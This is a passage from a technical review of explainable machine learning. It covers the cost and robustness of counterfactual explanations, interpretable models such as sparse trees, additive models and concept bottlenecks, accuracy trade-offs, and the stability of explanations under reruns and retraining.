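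Causal consistency is the least developed of these requirements. Changing features independently can produce advice to get a higher degree and become younger. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such results after the search, which takes little computation but can leave fewer counterfactuals than the user requested. A search that accounts for all the consequences of a change needs an accurate causal model, which Wachter and colleagues consider extremely difficult to build. Artelt and colleagues found no existing results on the computational difficulty of causal counterfactuals.

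### Recent timings

Another way to save time is to train a network to generate counterfactuals. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for data such as heart signals and sensor readings. The method first compresses a series into 8 to 64 numbers. A network then alters these numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a series. During training, the network that alters the numbers receives a reward of 1 if the classifier gives the new series the desired label and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Training this network requires only the classifier's predictions.

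Once trained, the network produces a counterfactual in milliseconds. Li and colleagues compared it with four methods that run a new search for every series, using 13 datasets. Training took up most of the total time on small test sets such as Coffee, with 28 series, where the other methods could finish sooner. On the largest test sets, such as FreezerRegularTrain, with 2,850 series, the trained network had the shortest total time. Training tries 50,000 candidates, which is about 1,800 per series for Coffee and fewer than 18 per series for FreezerRegularTrain.

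The generator does not guarantee that its counterfactuals will change the label. On average, about 95% did, and their total change from the originals was larger than for three of the four competing methods. However, they looked less unusual on three outlier tests.

The break-even calculation is the same as for trained explainers. Suppose training takes 600 seconds and cuts the time for each request from 2 seconds to 0.01. Training then saves time overall after 600 / (2 − 0.01) = 301.5, or 302 requests. If the old method took only half a second, the break-even point would be 1,225 requests. A lender that refuses 250 applicants a month and replaces its model every month would never make up the training time in either case, if each new model needs a new generator.

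*ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026), a study of clustering, shows how much the timings depend on the model. It finds counterfactuals for DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels isolated points as noise. The method selects points in the dense part of the target cluster and moves the input towards each one until it is close enough to join, so every counterfactual is valid.

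Each request was for ten counterfactuals, and the tests covered 30 datasets. The table shows average times and the share of valid results for two of those datasets. BayCon uses the results of earlier candidates to choose new ones, while Growing Spheres samples further and further from the input until the label changes. "Surrogate" means the method searched a classifier fitted to the cluster labels.

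| Method | Heart data, valid | Seconds | Diabetes data, valid | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDBSCAN | 100% | 1.2 | 100% | about 100 |
| ExDBSCAN with random target points | 100% | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.0004 |
| BayCon | 93% | 12 | 42% | about 10 |
| Growing Spheres, surrogate | 62% | 0.1 | 35% | 0.09 |
| DiCE, direct | 50% | 26 | 0% | 47 |
| DiCE, surrogate | 100% | about 500 | 100% | 87 |

The two versions of DiCE were the slowest methods overall. This test was unfavourable to DiCE because DBSCAN returns only a label, with no gradient or probability to guide a search. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast DiCE would run on a neural network with gradients.

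ExDBSCAN was about as slow as DiCE on the diabetes data. It spent nearly all of that time choosing the target points, since the random version took less than a millisecond. In return, ExDBSCAN's counterfactuals were more than a fifth closer to the original on both datasets, and more varied. Choosing the best set of points is NP-hard, so the method adds them one at a time. In a separate check on ten datasets, this shortcut found the best possible set of ten points in 90% of cases and was always within 5% of the optimum.

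### Changing the prediction and changing the world

A valid counterfactual is a fact about the model. Wachter and colleagues write that counterfactuals describe beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That trust would vanish if the person had another star sign, even though star signs do not make people trustworthy.

One of DiCE's counterfactuals for census data had the same weakness. It raised a person's predicted income above $50,000 by changing their marital status to married, along with adding a professional school degree and longer working hours. Married people in the data earned more, and the model had learned that correlation. Changing marital status in the input can therefore change the prediction, but getting married does not itself raise a person's pay.

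How much this matters depends on whether the model's output decides the outcome or only predicts it. The lender's score decides the loan, so an applicant who reaches £56,000 with the same two debts will get it, provided the lender has not changed the model. A medical risk score only predicts an illness. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an insulin level of 154.3 would give one patient a diabetes risk score of 0.51. A drug that produced that insulin level would change the score, but might not change the patient's chance of developing diabetes.

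Even when the score decides the outcome, a real change can affect several inputs. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) contrasts DiCE, which relies on the trained model, with Judea Pearl's approach, which uses a causal model to work out what else a change would affect. If a raise of £10,000 lets the toy applicant pay off one debt, an income of £40,000 is enough. If a job paying £56,000 requires a car loan, the applicant will have three debts and a score of −0.8, and the lender will refuse again. Querying the model can't show which of these would happen, because the lender's formula contains no information about how income affects debts.

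## What does a model give up to be interpretable from the start?

An interpretable architecture needs no separate explanation, but developers may have to search for a long time to find a small enough model, add extra labels to the training data, or accept more errors.

### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree's prediction is the one stored in the leaf that an input reaches. A rule list is an ordered set of IF-THEN rules in which only the first matching rule counts. For the toy lender, a rule list might be:

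1. IF income is at least 56 AND there are at most two debts THEN approve.
2. ELSE IF income is at least 24 AND there are no debts THEN approve.
3. ELSE refuse.

The usual applicant, with an income of 30 and two debts, matches neither of the first two rules, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with an income of 45 and one debt would get the loan under the lender's original formula but not under this list. If the list only explained the formula, this mismatch would reduce its fidelity. Here the list makes the decision, so the explanation is correct, but the applicant does not get the loan.

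A tree is sparse if it has few leaves. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar, McTavish and colleagues set a maximum depth and look for the tree that minimises

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of leaves.

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

Standard programs build a tree greedily, choosing whichever split looks best at each point. This is fast but can miss the best tree, as in the XOR example. Finding the best tree is NP-hard. With *k* yes-or-no features and a depth of *d*, an exhaustive search may have to solve about (2*k*)^*d* subproblems. For 100 features, that is 8 million at depth three and 320 billion at depth five.

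*Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) compared 18 ways of organising this search, with a 15-minute limit per run. At the larger depths, the search ran out of time on almost every dataset under every strategy. A search that runs out of time still returns the best tree it has found, but without proof that no better tree exists.

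The search clearly adds training time, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points on some datasets. But Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found no such gain on 79 classification datasets. GOSDT, which searches for optimal sparse trees, took about 100 times as long to train as the greedy method. Its trees were clearly smaller but, if anything, slightly less accurate. Optimal trees can be less accurate because the best tree for the training data may not be the best for new data, and because the penalty on leaves gives up some accuracy for a smaller tree.

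Babbar and colleagues' method, SPLIT, avoids most of the search by searching thoroughly only near the root and splitting greedily near the leaves, where greedy choices do little harm. On bike rental data, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and a simpler version took about one second. Both versions lost very little accuracy. A developer who doesn't need proof that the tree is optimal can get a good sparse tree quickly.

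### Additive models

An additive model sums a curve for each feature:

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, β₀ is a constant, and *g* converts the outcome to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds.

The toy lender's formula is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. Suppose the income curve instead stopped rising at £60,000. An applicant with an income of £100,000 and three debts would then score 3 − 2.4 − 1.2 = −0.6 instead of 1.4, and the lender would refuse the loan for a reason anyone could see on the income curve.

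As *FlagGAM* (2026) describes, neural additive models learn each feature's curve with a neural network, while explainable boosting machines (EBMs) use boosted trees. Each tree in an EBM's main stage uses a single feature and corrects some of the remaining error. The trees for each feature add up to one curve. To explain a prediction, one lists the values of the curves. The model has already computed these, so explaining a prediction from the bank's 87 features takes no extra model calls, whereas KernelSHAP may need a thousand or more.

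The drawback is that no feature can change the effect of another, so the model can't represent XOR, where the output is yes only if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is yes. That would require *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0) and *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1) to be above some threshold, and *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0) and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1) to be below it. This is impossible because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two.

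EBMs can therefore include terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that such terms substantially improve accuracy. EBMs still can't capture patterns that depend on three features at once, but more flexible models don't always learn those either. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tests models on an outcome that depends on parity (odd or even) across two groups of three features. The EBM did no better than chance, and neither did XGBoost or LightGBM, another boosted-tree program.

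EBMs and other flexible readable models take longer to train than the simplest ones, but training is still manageable. Billa and colleagues gave each final model one processor core and five minutes, and choosing the settings could take up to another 100 minutes. The flexible models needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest ones.

### Concept bottlenecks

An additive model is little help with photographs, because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. A concept bottleneck model first translates the image into concepts that people recognise, then predicts from those concepts alone:

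*ĉ* = *h*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *g*(*ĉ*).

The network *h* turns the image *x* into a score for each concept, and *g* turns the scores into a prediction. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the concepts might include "irregular border" and "several colours". A doctor can read the scores, correct any that look wrong and run *g* again.

The main extra cost is labelling. Training typically requires a label for every concept as well as for the final answer (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). For 10,000 images and 20 concepts, that means 200,000 concept labels, which would take about 167 hours at three seconds each. For skin lesions, the labeller may have to be a dermatologist. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method that learns from a black-box "teacher" model instead of manual concept labels. This removes most of the cost, but without labels it is harder to check that a concept means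 what its name suggests.

### How concepts leak

Each score in a concept bottleneck must encode only its named concept for the bottleneck to be interpretable. In practice, scores often also encode other information that helps the prediction, which is called leakage.

Suppose the score for "irregular border" is meant to be the probability that the border is irregular. Training also rewards the network for getting the diagnosis right, so it may learn to give irregular lesions a score of 0.91 if they look malignant and 0.89 if they look benign. The second step can then separate them with a cutoff of 0.90. A doctor would see a score of about 90% in both cases and not know what distinguished them.

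Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the doctor confirms that a benign lesion has an irregular border and correctly raises the border score from 0.89 to 1, the model wrongly switches its diagnosis to malignant. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as a threat to both interpretability and the ability to intervene.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would erase the difference between 0.89 and 0.91, but *Measuring Leakage* notes that this weakens leakage without eliminating it. Ten yes-or-no concepts still allow 1,024 combinations, and a network could use the unlikely ones to encode extra information.

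Another design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. This can improve accuracy, but it leaves more room for hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) measures two kinds of leakage: extra information about the final answer, and information about other concepts. It reports both in concept embedding models, where the first is present by design. Some of a bottleneck's accuracy may therefore come from information that nobody can read.

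### Is there an accuracy penalty?

Rudin argues that interpretable models for tabular data often give up no accuracy. When the features are already meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Analysts who can read a model can find and fix problems in the data, which may make the final model more accurate. If many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is readable.

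Older results give this some support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a study in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. But the last 10% can matter. Suppose always guessing the most common answer is wrong in 30% of cases and the best model is wrong in 10%. A simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong in 12%, a fifth more errors than the best model makes.

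Guidotti and colleagues disagree with Rudin about the present situation. They write that developers still often have to choose between black boxes and readable models with limited performance, and propose using more sophisticated algorithms to find better readable models.

EBMs, which are additive models built from boosted trees, are a good test of the dispute. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes such models as very powerful. Billa and colleagues compared readable models on 216 datasets, and EBMs came first overall. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, followed closely on regression tasks, which predict a number. On classification tasks, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other models performed similarly to one another. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy readable models give up.

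TabArena, a benchmark from Erickson, Purucker and colleagues' *TabArena* (2025), does include both. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The table shows results that *TabAbax* (2026) reported in November. Elo rates a method by how often it beats the others, as in chess, and a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines improvability as how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, averaged over all datasets.

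| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated method | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

XGBoost's lead of 116 points means it should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, but the difference in error is usually modest. If the best method on a typical dataset made 100 errors, these averages would correspond to about 122 for XGBoost, 127 for the EBM and 153 for the linear model. So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for EBMs against boosted trees, but much less well for plain linear models.

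Rudin's claim does not hold for the newest black boxes, which did not exist when she was writing. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, a large network that was trained on many other tables and needs no tuning for a new one. It leads the EBM by 737 points, so it should beat the EBM on almost 99% of datasets, and in the same example it would make about 105 errors. A bank that compares an EBM only with XGBoost would now underestimate how much accuracy it gives up for readability.

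Erickson and colleagues tuned every model for accuracy, not readability, and averaged eight fits of each conventional one. In regression, averaging eight additive models gives another additive model, but averaging the probabilities from eight additive classifiers generally does not. The scores may therefore overstate how well a readable EBM performs. The benchmark also leaves out data that changes over time, such as fraud patterns, so the results may not apply there.

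The loss in accuracy also varies with the task. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared XGBoost with additive models on 24 datasets. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of the 14 regression datasets, but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets.

Recent bottlenecks give up little accuracy on images. *AnyBottle* reports that its method matched its teacher on most of six datasets. It came within two percentage points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did better than the teacher on flowers. The skin lesion result is less impressive because the teacher itself was weak. Matching a teacher also shows only that the bottleneck lost little accuracy compared with that teacher, and leakage could account for some of the bottleneck's accuracy.

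The accuracy gap depends heavily on the data and on the model used for comparison, so developers need to measure it for their own task. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a small decision tree, then trying an additive model and then more complex models, and checking how much accuracy each step adds.

### Are readable models cheap to question?

The weights of a linear model are easy to read, but some questions about its behaviour are still hard to answer. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) worked out how hard several questions are for three types of model with yes-or-no features. Many concern a sufficient set, a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Each question has a local version, about one input, and a global version, about all inputs.

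In the table, "easy" means polynomial time, and "hard" again means no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every case. "Harder" marks the more difficult version when both are hard. The linear model is a weighted sum with a threshold.

| Question | Tree, local / global | Linear model, local / global | Neural network, local / global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | easy / easy | easy / hard | hard / hard |
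| How small can a sufficient set be? | hard / easy | easy / hard | harder / hard |
| If only these features stay fixed, how often does the decision stay the same? | easy / easy | hard / hard | hard / hard |
| Is this feature redundant? | hard / easy | hard / hard | harder / hard |
| Is this feature necessary? | easy / easy | easy / easy | easy / hard |

A small scorecard shows why global questions can be hard for a linear model. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for savings, and approves applicants with at least 4 points. The local question is easy for an applicant with a steady job, because the job alone guarantees approval. In general, one can find an applicant's smallest sufficient set of features by adding them in order of their contribution until the rest can no longer change the decision.

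Savings never affect a decision, even though the weights suggest that they help. They could change the outcome only for someone with exactly 3 points from the other features, and those points always add up to an even number. This is easy to see with four features, but with 87 features and irregular weights, one may have to find out whether any of 2⁸⁶ combinations falls just short of the threshold. A linear classifier is a special case of an additive model, so questions that are hard for linear classifiers are at least as hard for additive models.

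For trees, global questions are sometimes easier than local ones. A single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets of features that stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. Finding the smallest may require searching through many of them. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one minimal set globally. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, in any order. For a tree, each check is easy because it only involves comparing pairs of leaves.

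The same approach works for a neural network if a program can check whether a set of features is sufficient. The global question then takes about one check per feature, although each check may be slow. The local question may take exponentially many checks.

### Combining readable models

Many accurate models are ensembles of simpler ones. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that whether an ensemble of readable models is also easy to interpret depends on the type and number of models it combines.

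For a fixed number of trees, polynomial-time algorithms can check whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the decision, find the smallest change that alters it, and compute Shapley values for independent features. The work grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the number of trees. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32³ = 32,768 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check quickly, but 100 such trees have too many to check. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for a single tree.

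Combining just two linear models can make even checking a sufficient set hard. One model can test whether a weighted sum is at least 100, and the other whether the same sum is at most 100. Both conditions hold only when the sum is exactly 100, and deciding whether some numbers from a given set add up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem.

Shrinking the models in an ensemble doesn't remove the difficulty if there are many of them. The 2025 paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones for anyone who wants answers to these questions.

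These are worst-case results, and real models can be much easier, as the exact counterfactual solvers' timings showed for tree ensembles. Linear models also become easier when their weights are small whole numbers, as in the scorecard. For such models, the 2025 paper gives a fast method for computing Shapley values and counting how often a decision stays the same.

### When a readable model becomes unreadable

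People could find a few deep trees harder to read than the theory suggests, even if such trees may suit a computer. A full tree has 32 leaves at depth five, 64 at depth six and 1,024 at depth ten. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary trees to depth six for this reason. The number of leaves seems to matter more than depth. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable, and preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

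A large tree can also remain readable for a single decision. With a tree of depth ten, an applicant needs to follow only ten tests, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everyone has to examine all 1,024 leaves.

Additive models grow differently. The bank's 87 features would need 87 curves, which is a lot to study but possible. The features also form 87 × 86 / 2 = 3,741 pairs. If the model used a heat map for every pair, looking at each for ten seconds would take more than ten hours. Developers can include only the most useful pairs, but the model may then lose some accuracy.

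Predictions with more than two classes are even harder to interpret. A model that recognises 26 letters may need 26 curves for each feature, one per letter. Even if the curve for "A" rises, a higher value of that feature can make "A" less likely, because the curves for other letters may rise faster. Readers therefore can't interpret one curve without looking at the others.

*Interpretability-by-Design* directly measures the trade-off between readability and accuracy. Its model, CALM, avoids heat maps by giving a feature different curves under different conditions. For example, a lender's model could use one curve for debts when income is below £40,000 and another when it is higher. A depth setting controls how many conditions the model can combine. On the regression datasets where XGBoost beat the ordinary additive model, CALM closed a median of 17% of the gap at depth one, 37% at depth two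 and 49% at depth three. Each increase in depth also gave the reader more curves to follow.

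## Do explanations survive reruns, small input changes and retraining?

An interpretable model's explanation stays the same unless someone retrains the model. Post-hoc explanations can change even without retraining, after a rerun or a slight change in the input.

### Running the same method twice

To measure the effect of reruns, one explains the same input *R* times with different random samples and compares every pair of results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation:

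consistency = [2 / (*R*(*R* − 1))] × Σ ρ(*e*₁, *e*₂)

The sum is over all pairs of runs, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the feature scores from the two runs in a pair. The correlation ρ is 1 if both runs rank the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

When a method reports only a few features, a simpler measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

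Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 altered copies per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied. LIME was less stable on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time). For two patients, the average Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.26 and 0.18, so two runs typically shared only one or two features.

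LIME can also be fairly steady. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an average agreement between rankings of 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1, across ten runs on each of 100 images. This test was more lenient because it ranked only the ten image regions with the largest average scores, which would usually leave out a region that looked important in only one run.

In a larger comparison, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets. They counted how many top features had a reliable order, meaning their scores overlapped little across the runs. On random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and LIME did at least as well as DiCE in 88% to 100%. These measurements support Sovrano and colleagues' higher stability score for SHAP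 than for LIME, at least for reruns. The result for DiCE is harder to interpret, because the test ranked features by importance and did not check whether DiCE's counterfactuals worked.

### What more samples cost

LIME's explanations vary because it alters copies of the input at random, and its weighting of those copies can make the variation worse. Suppose an image has 20 regions. LIME keeps or removes each at random, so a typical copy lacks about ten. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates that at σ = 0.25, LIME's default neighbourhood width for images, a copy that lacks one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷ and a copy that lacks ten has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

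Copies with one missing region therefore matter far more than the others, but only about one random copy in 50,000 is like this, so a run with 16,384 copies usually contains none. The fit then depends mostly on a penalty that LIME uses to keep its scores small. On one example image, two runs of that size had a Jaccard index below 0.4.

Tan and colleagues propose drawing nearby copies more often instead of giving them more weight. This converges on the same explanation with far fewer copies. But at the default width, their formula removes any given region from only about one copy in nine million, so almost every copy would be the original image. Reruns would agree because the method had hardly tested the model. To be informative as well as stable, the method also needs a wider neighbourhood or a different way of altering the image.

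Even with sensible weights, reducing the noise requires many more model calls. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves, for a variant of LIME, that the number of samples needed to guarantee a given error grows as 1/error², so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, adds samples only when they are needed. Each time LIME selects a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is clearly ahead of the runner-up. If the test on *n* copies gives a *p*-value of *p*, the number of copies needed for a significance level of α is about

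*n*′ = *n* × (*Z*_α / *Z*_p)²,

where *Z*_p is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.05, a *p*-value of 0.2 calls for about 3,800 copies, and a *p*-value of 0.4 calls for about 42,000. If two features are equally important, no number of copies will separate them, so the method needs an upper limit. For the sepsis network, a limit of 100,000 copies raised the Jaccard index of the top five features from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other. This can take up to a hundred times as many model calls as the original runs.

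Fixing the random seed also makes LIME's reruns identical, as *Green LIME* (2025) notes, but another seed could still have produced a different explanation.

### Explaining a similar input

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, tested how much explanations differ between similar cases, using 18 real datasets and three boosted-tree programs. For each case, they took the *K* nearest cases with the same prediction and found the explanation least like the original one. They repeated this for every *K* from 1 to 20 and averaged the results:

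robustness = (1/20) × Σ (lowest similarity among the *K* nearest cases)

Anchors scored 0.221 and LORE scored 0.225, while a single surrogate tree for the whole model scored 0.439. LORE fits a small decision tree around each input and reads a rule from it. Neighbouring cases often reach the same leaf of a global tree and so get the same rule, whereas LORE and Anchors start a new search for every case. The scoring is strict, because a condition that appears in only one of two rules adds nothing to the score.

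LIME scored highest, at 0.978, about four times LORE's score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the study compared feature scores by the angle between them and rules by the distance between their thresholds. LIME was also quite sensitive to its settings, and 0.978 is its average under the best ones. The result is still surprising, given LIME's poor reputation for stability, and it shows that results for one kind of robustness imply little about another.

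LIME's explanations were also the least faithful. Piaggesi and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between differences in explanations and differences in the model's predictions, which was only 0.230 for LIME. SHAP, by contrast, was the most faithful of the methods that score features, but its robustness was only 0.373. A method that gave everyone the same explanation would get a perfect robustness score but be useless. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem, in which linear surrogates were highly stable but too simple, and more flexible surrogates fitted better but varied more.

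An explanation should change when the model starts to behave differently. Suppose the toy lender's score rises by 0.05 for each extra £1,000 of income up to £60,000 and then stops rising. The correct slope is 0.05 for an applicant who earns £59,000 and zero for one who earns £61,000. A surrogate with a wide neighbourhood might give both applicants a slope of about 0.025, which is stable but wrong for both.

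Conti and colleagues describe some newer measures that try to allow for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or internal activations, instead of the change in the input. A large change in the explanation then counts for less if the model also reacted strongly. But the output-based measure would still penalise the correct slopes in this example, because the two applicants' scores are almost the same. *Which LIME should I trust?* notes that users who see explanations vary can't tell whether the cause is the method or the model.

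### When advice has to jump

Counterfactuals can change abruptly even for a simple model. For example, under the lender's original formula, two applicants with two debts each can get different advice if one earns £27,000 and the other £29,000. If a £12,000 change in income counts as much as clearing one debt, the closest counterfactual for the first applicant is to clear both debts. For the second, it is to clear one debt and earn £40,000. The advice switches at an income of £28,000 because debts come in whole numbers.

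Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method that provides recourse can always avoid such jumps. In their definition, an attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change that the person can make and that achieves their goal. It is robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes it jump. For almost any goal that depends on the model's output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can have both properties. The theorem also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between a counterfactual and the original input is a list of feature changes, which counts as an attribution.

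A model with one feature, *x*, and the score *x*² is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a person wants to raise their score by at least 1 and can change *x* by at most 2.

1. Increasing *x* by 2 raises the score by (*x* + 2)² − *x*² = 4*x* + 4. This is enough if *x* is at least −0.75.
2. By symmetry, decreasing *x* works if *x* is at most 0.75.
3. Below −0.75, only a decrease works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75, only an increase works, so it must be positive.
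4. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But there the person could succeed by moving in either direction, and an attribution of zero doesn't point in any direction.

The conflict disappears if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. The closest counterfactual is then unique and moves smoothly with the input. The lender's formula would meet this condition if applicants could have fractions of a debt. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to cause problems for some inputs. The exact points where the advice jumps may be rare, but everyone near one has a close neighbour who gets very different advice.

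They recommend putting recourse ahead of robustness when the two conflict, and suggest showing people several options instead of one. Both applicants in the example could then see the same list: earn £56,000, earn £40,000 and clear one debt, or clear both debts.

### When the lender changes its model

The usual refused applicant could earn £56,000 or clear both debts. Clearing both debts still worked when retraining changed the constant in the lender's formula from −1.2 to −1.4. If the constant changes to −1.6 instead, the two counterfactuals score

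- 0.05 × 56 − 0.8 × 2 − 1.6 = −0.4
- 0.05 × 30 − 0.8 × 0 − 1.6 = −0.1

and the lender refuses both. The applicant would now need £64,000 with two debts or £32,000 with none.

To measure robustness to retraining, one has to specify which changes might happen. For a counterfactual *x*′ and a set of possible new models *Q*, the robustness is

*R*(*x*′) = probability that a model drawn from *Q* still gives *x*′ the desired decision.

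If constants of −1.0, −1.2, −1.4 and −1.6 are equally likely, the £56,000 counterfactual has a robustness of 50% and clearing both debts has a robustness of 75%. Both figures depend on which future models are considered.

*Robust to Which Model Change?*, a benchmark published in September 2026, applies this measure to eight methods on four datasets. The researchers trained five small neural networks on each dataset and generated counterfactuals for each network. They then tested the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of the network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change:

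- a new random initialisation
- resampling the training data with repeats (bootstrap retraining)
- deleting some of the data
- adding data
- flipping some of the labels
- new training settings
- a new architecture
- small, bounded changes to the network's parameters

The table shows how many counterfactuals were still valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change, for the breast cancer data and for HELOC, a home loan dataset. Distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations. RobX appears twice because the researchers tested two settings.

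| Method | What it prepares for | Breast cancer, still valid | Distance | HELOC, still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | Small random parameter changes | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Wachter's search | Nothing | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| RBR | Shifts in the data | 77.1% | 1.10 | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| Nearest approved case | Nothing | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| ROAR-LIME | Changes to a local surrogate | 94.9% | 1.23 | 92.7% | 0.48 |
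| BetaRCE | Retraining, using 32 sample models | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | All parameter changes in a small range | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | Small changes to the input | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | Small changes to the input | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

Whether a counterfactual survives depends on how the model changes. APΔS was designed to produce counterfactuals that survive bounded parameter changes. On the breast cancer data, 94% of them did, but only 11% survived a new initialisation. Bounded changes also altered the fewest of the networks' predictions, 0.95% on average, compared with 4.57% for a new initialisation and 4.92% for bootstrap retraining.

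Changing less than 5% of predictions can invalidate most counterfactuals because the changes are concentrated near the decision threshold, where the closest counterfactuals also lie. Allowing for larger parameter changes in APΔS did not solve the problem. With its parameter range set from independently retrained networks, APΔS found no counterfactuals in a small trial. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters, so a range wide enough to include both also includes many networks that behave quite differently.

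RobX stayed above 99% for every dataset and every kind of change. It adds random noise to a candidate counterfactual and checks that the current model still gives the desired answer with a high and steady probability. If the candidate fails, RobX moves it towards a training case that passes. This takes a few hundredths of a second, but the resulting counterfactuals require larger changes from people. On HELOC, RobX's balanced setting produced counterfactuals more than twice as far from the original input as those from Wachter's search, and its strict setting produced ones about three times as far.

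A counterfactual further from the original input is not always more robust. On the diabetes data, the nearest approved cases were slightly further away than BetaRCE's counterfactuals, but 86% survived the change, compared with 99% of BetaRCE's. Validity before the change also matters. On the wine data, only 72.8% of ROAR-LIME's counterfactuals were valid to begin with. Of those, 93.1% survived, so 67.8% of requests produced a lasting counterfactual.

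The benchmark covers only small neural networks and numerical features. Its added data also comes from the same source as the training data, so RobX's results may not hold for a lender that retrains after a recession has changed who applies for loans.

*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons easier with a software library of nine robust methods, four ordinary ones and several tests. In its small example, a search for the nearest counterfactuals gave an average distance of 2.95, but none were robust to small parameter changes. The robust method RNCE took about as long and all its counterfactuals were robust, but their average distance was 6.03. MCER, another robust method, took 35 times as long as RNCE, and only 65% of its counterfactuals were robust.

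### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Interpretable models have their own version of the retraining problem. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* of a given type for which

loss(*f*) ≤ loss(best model) + ε,

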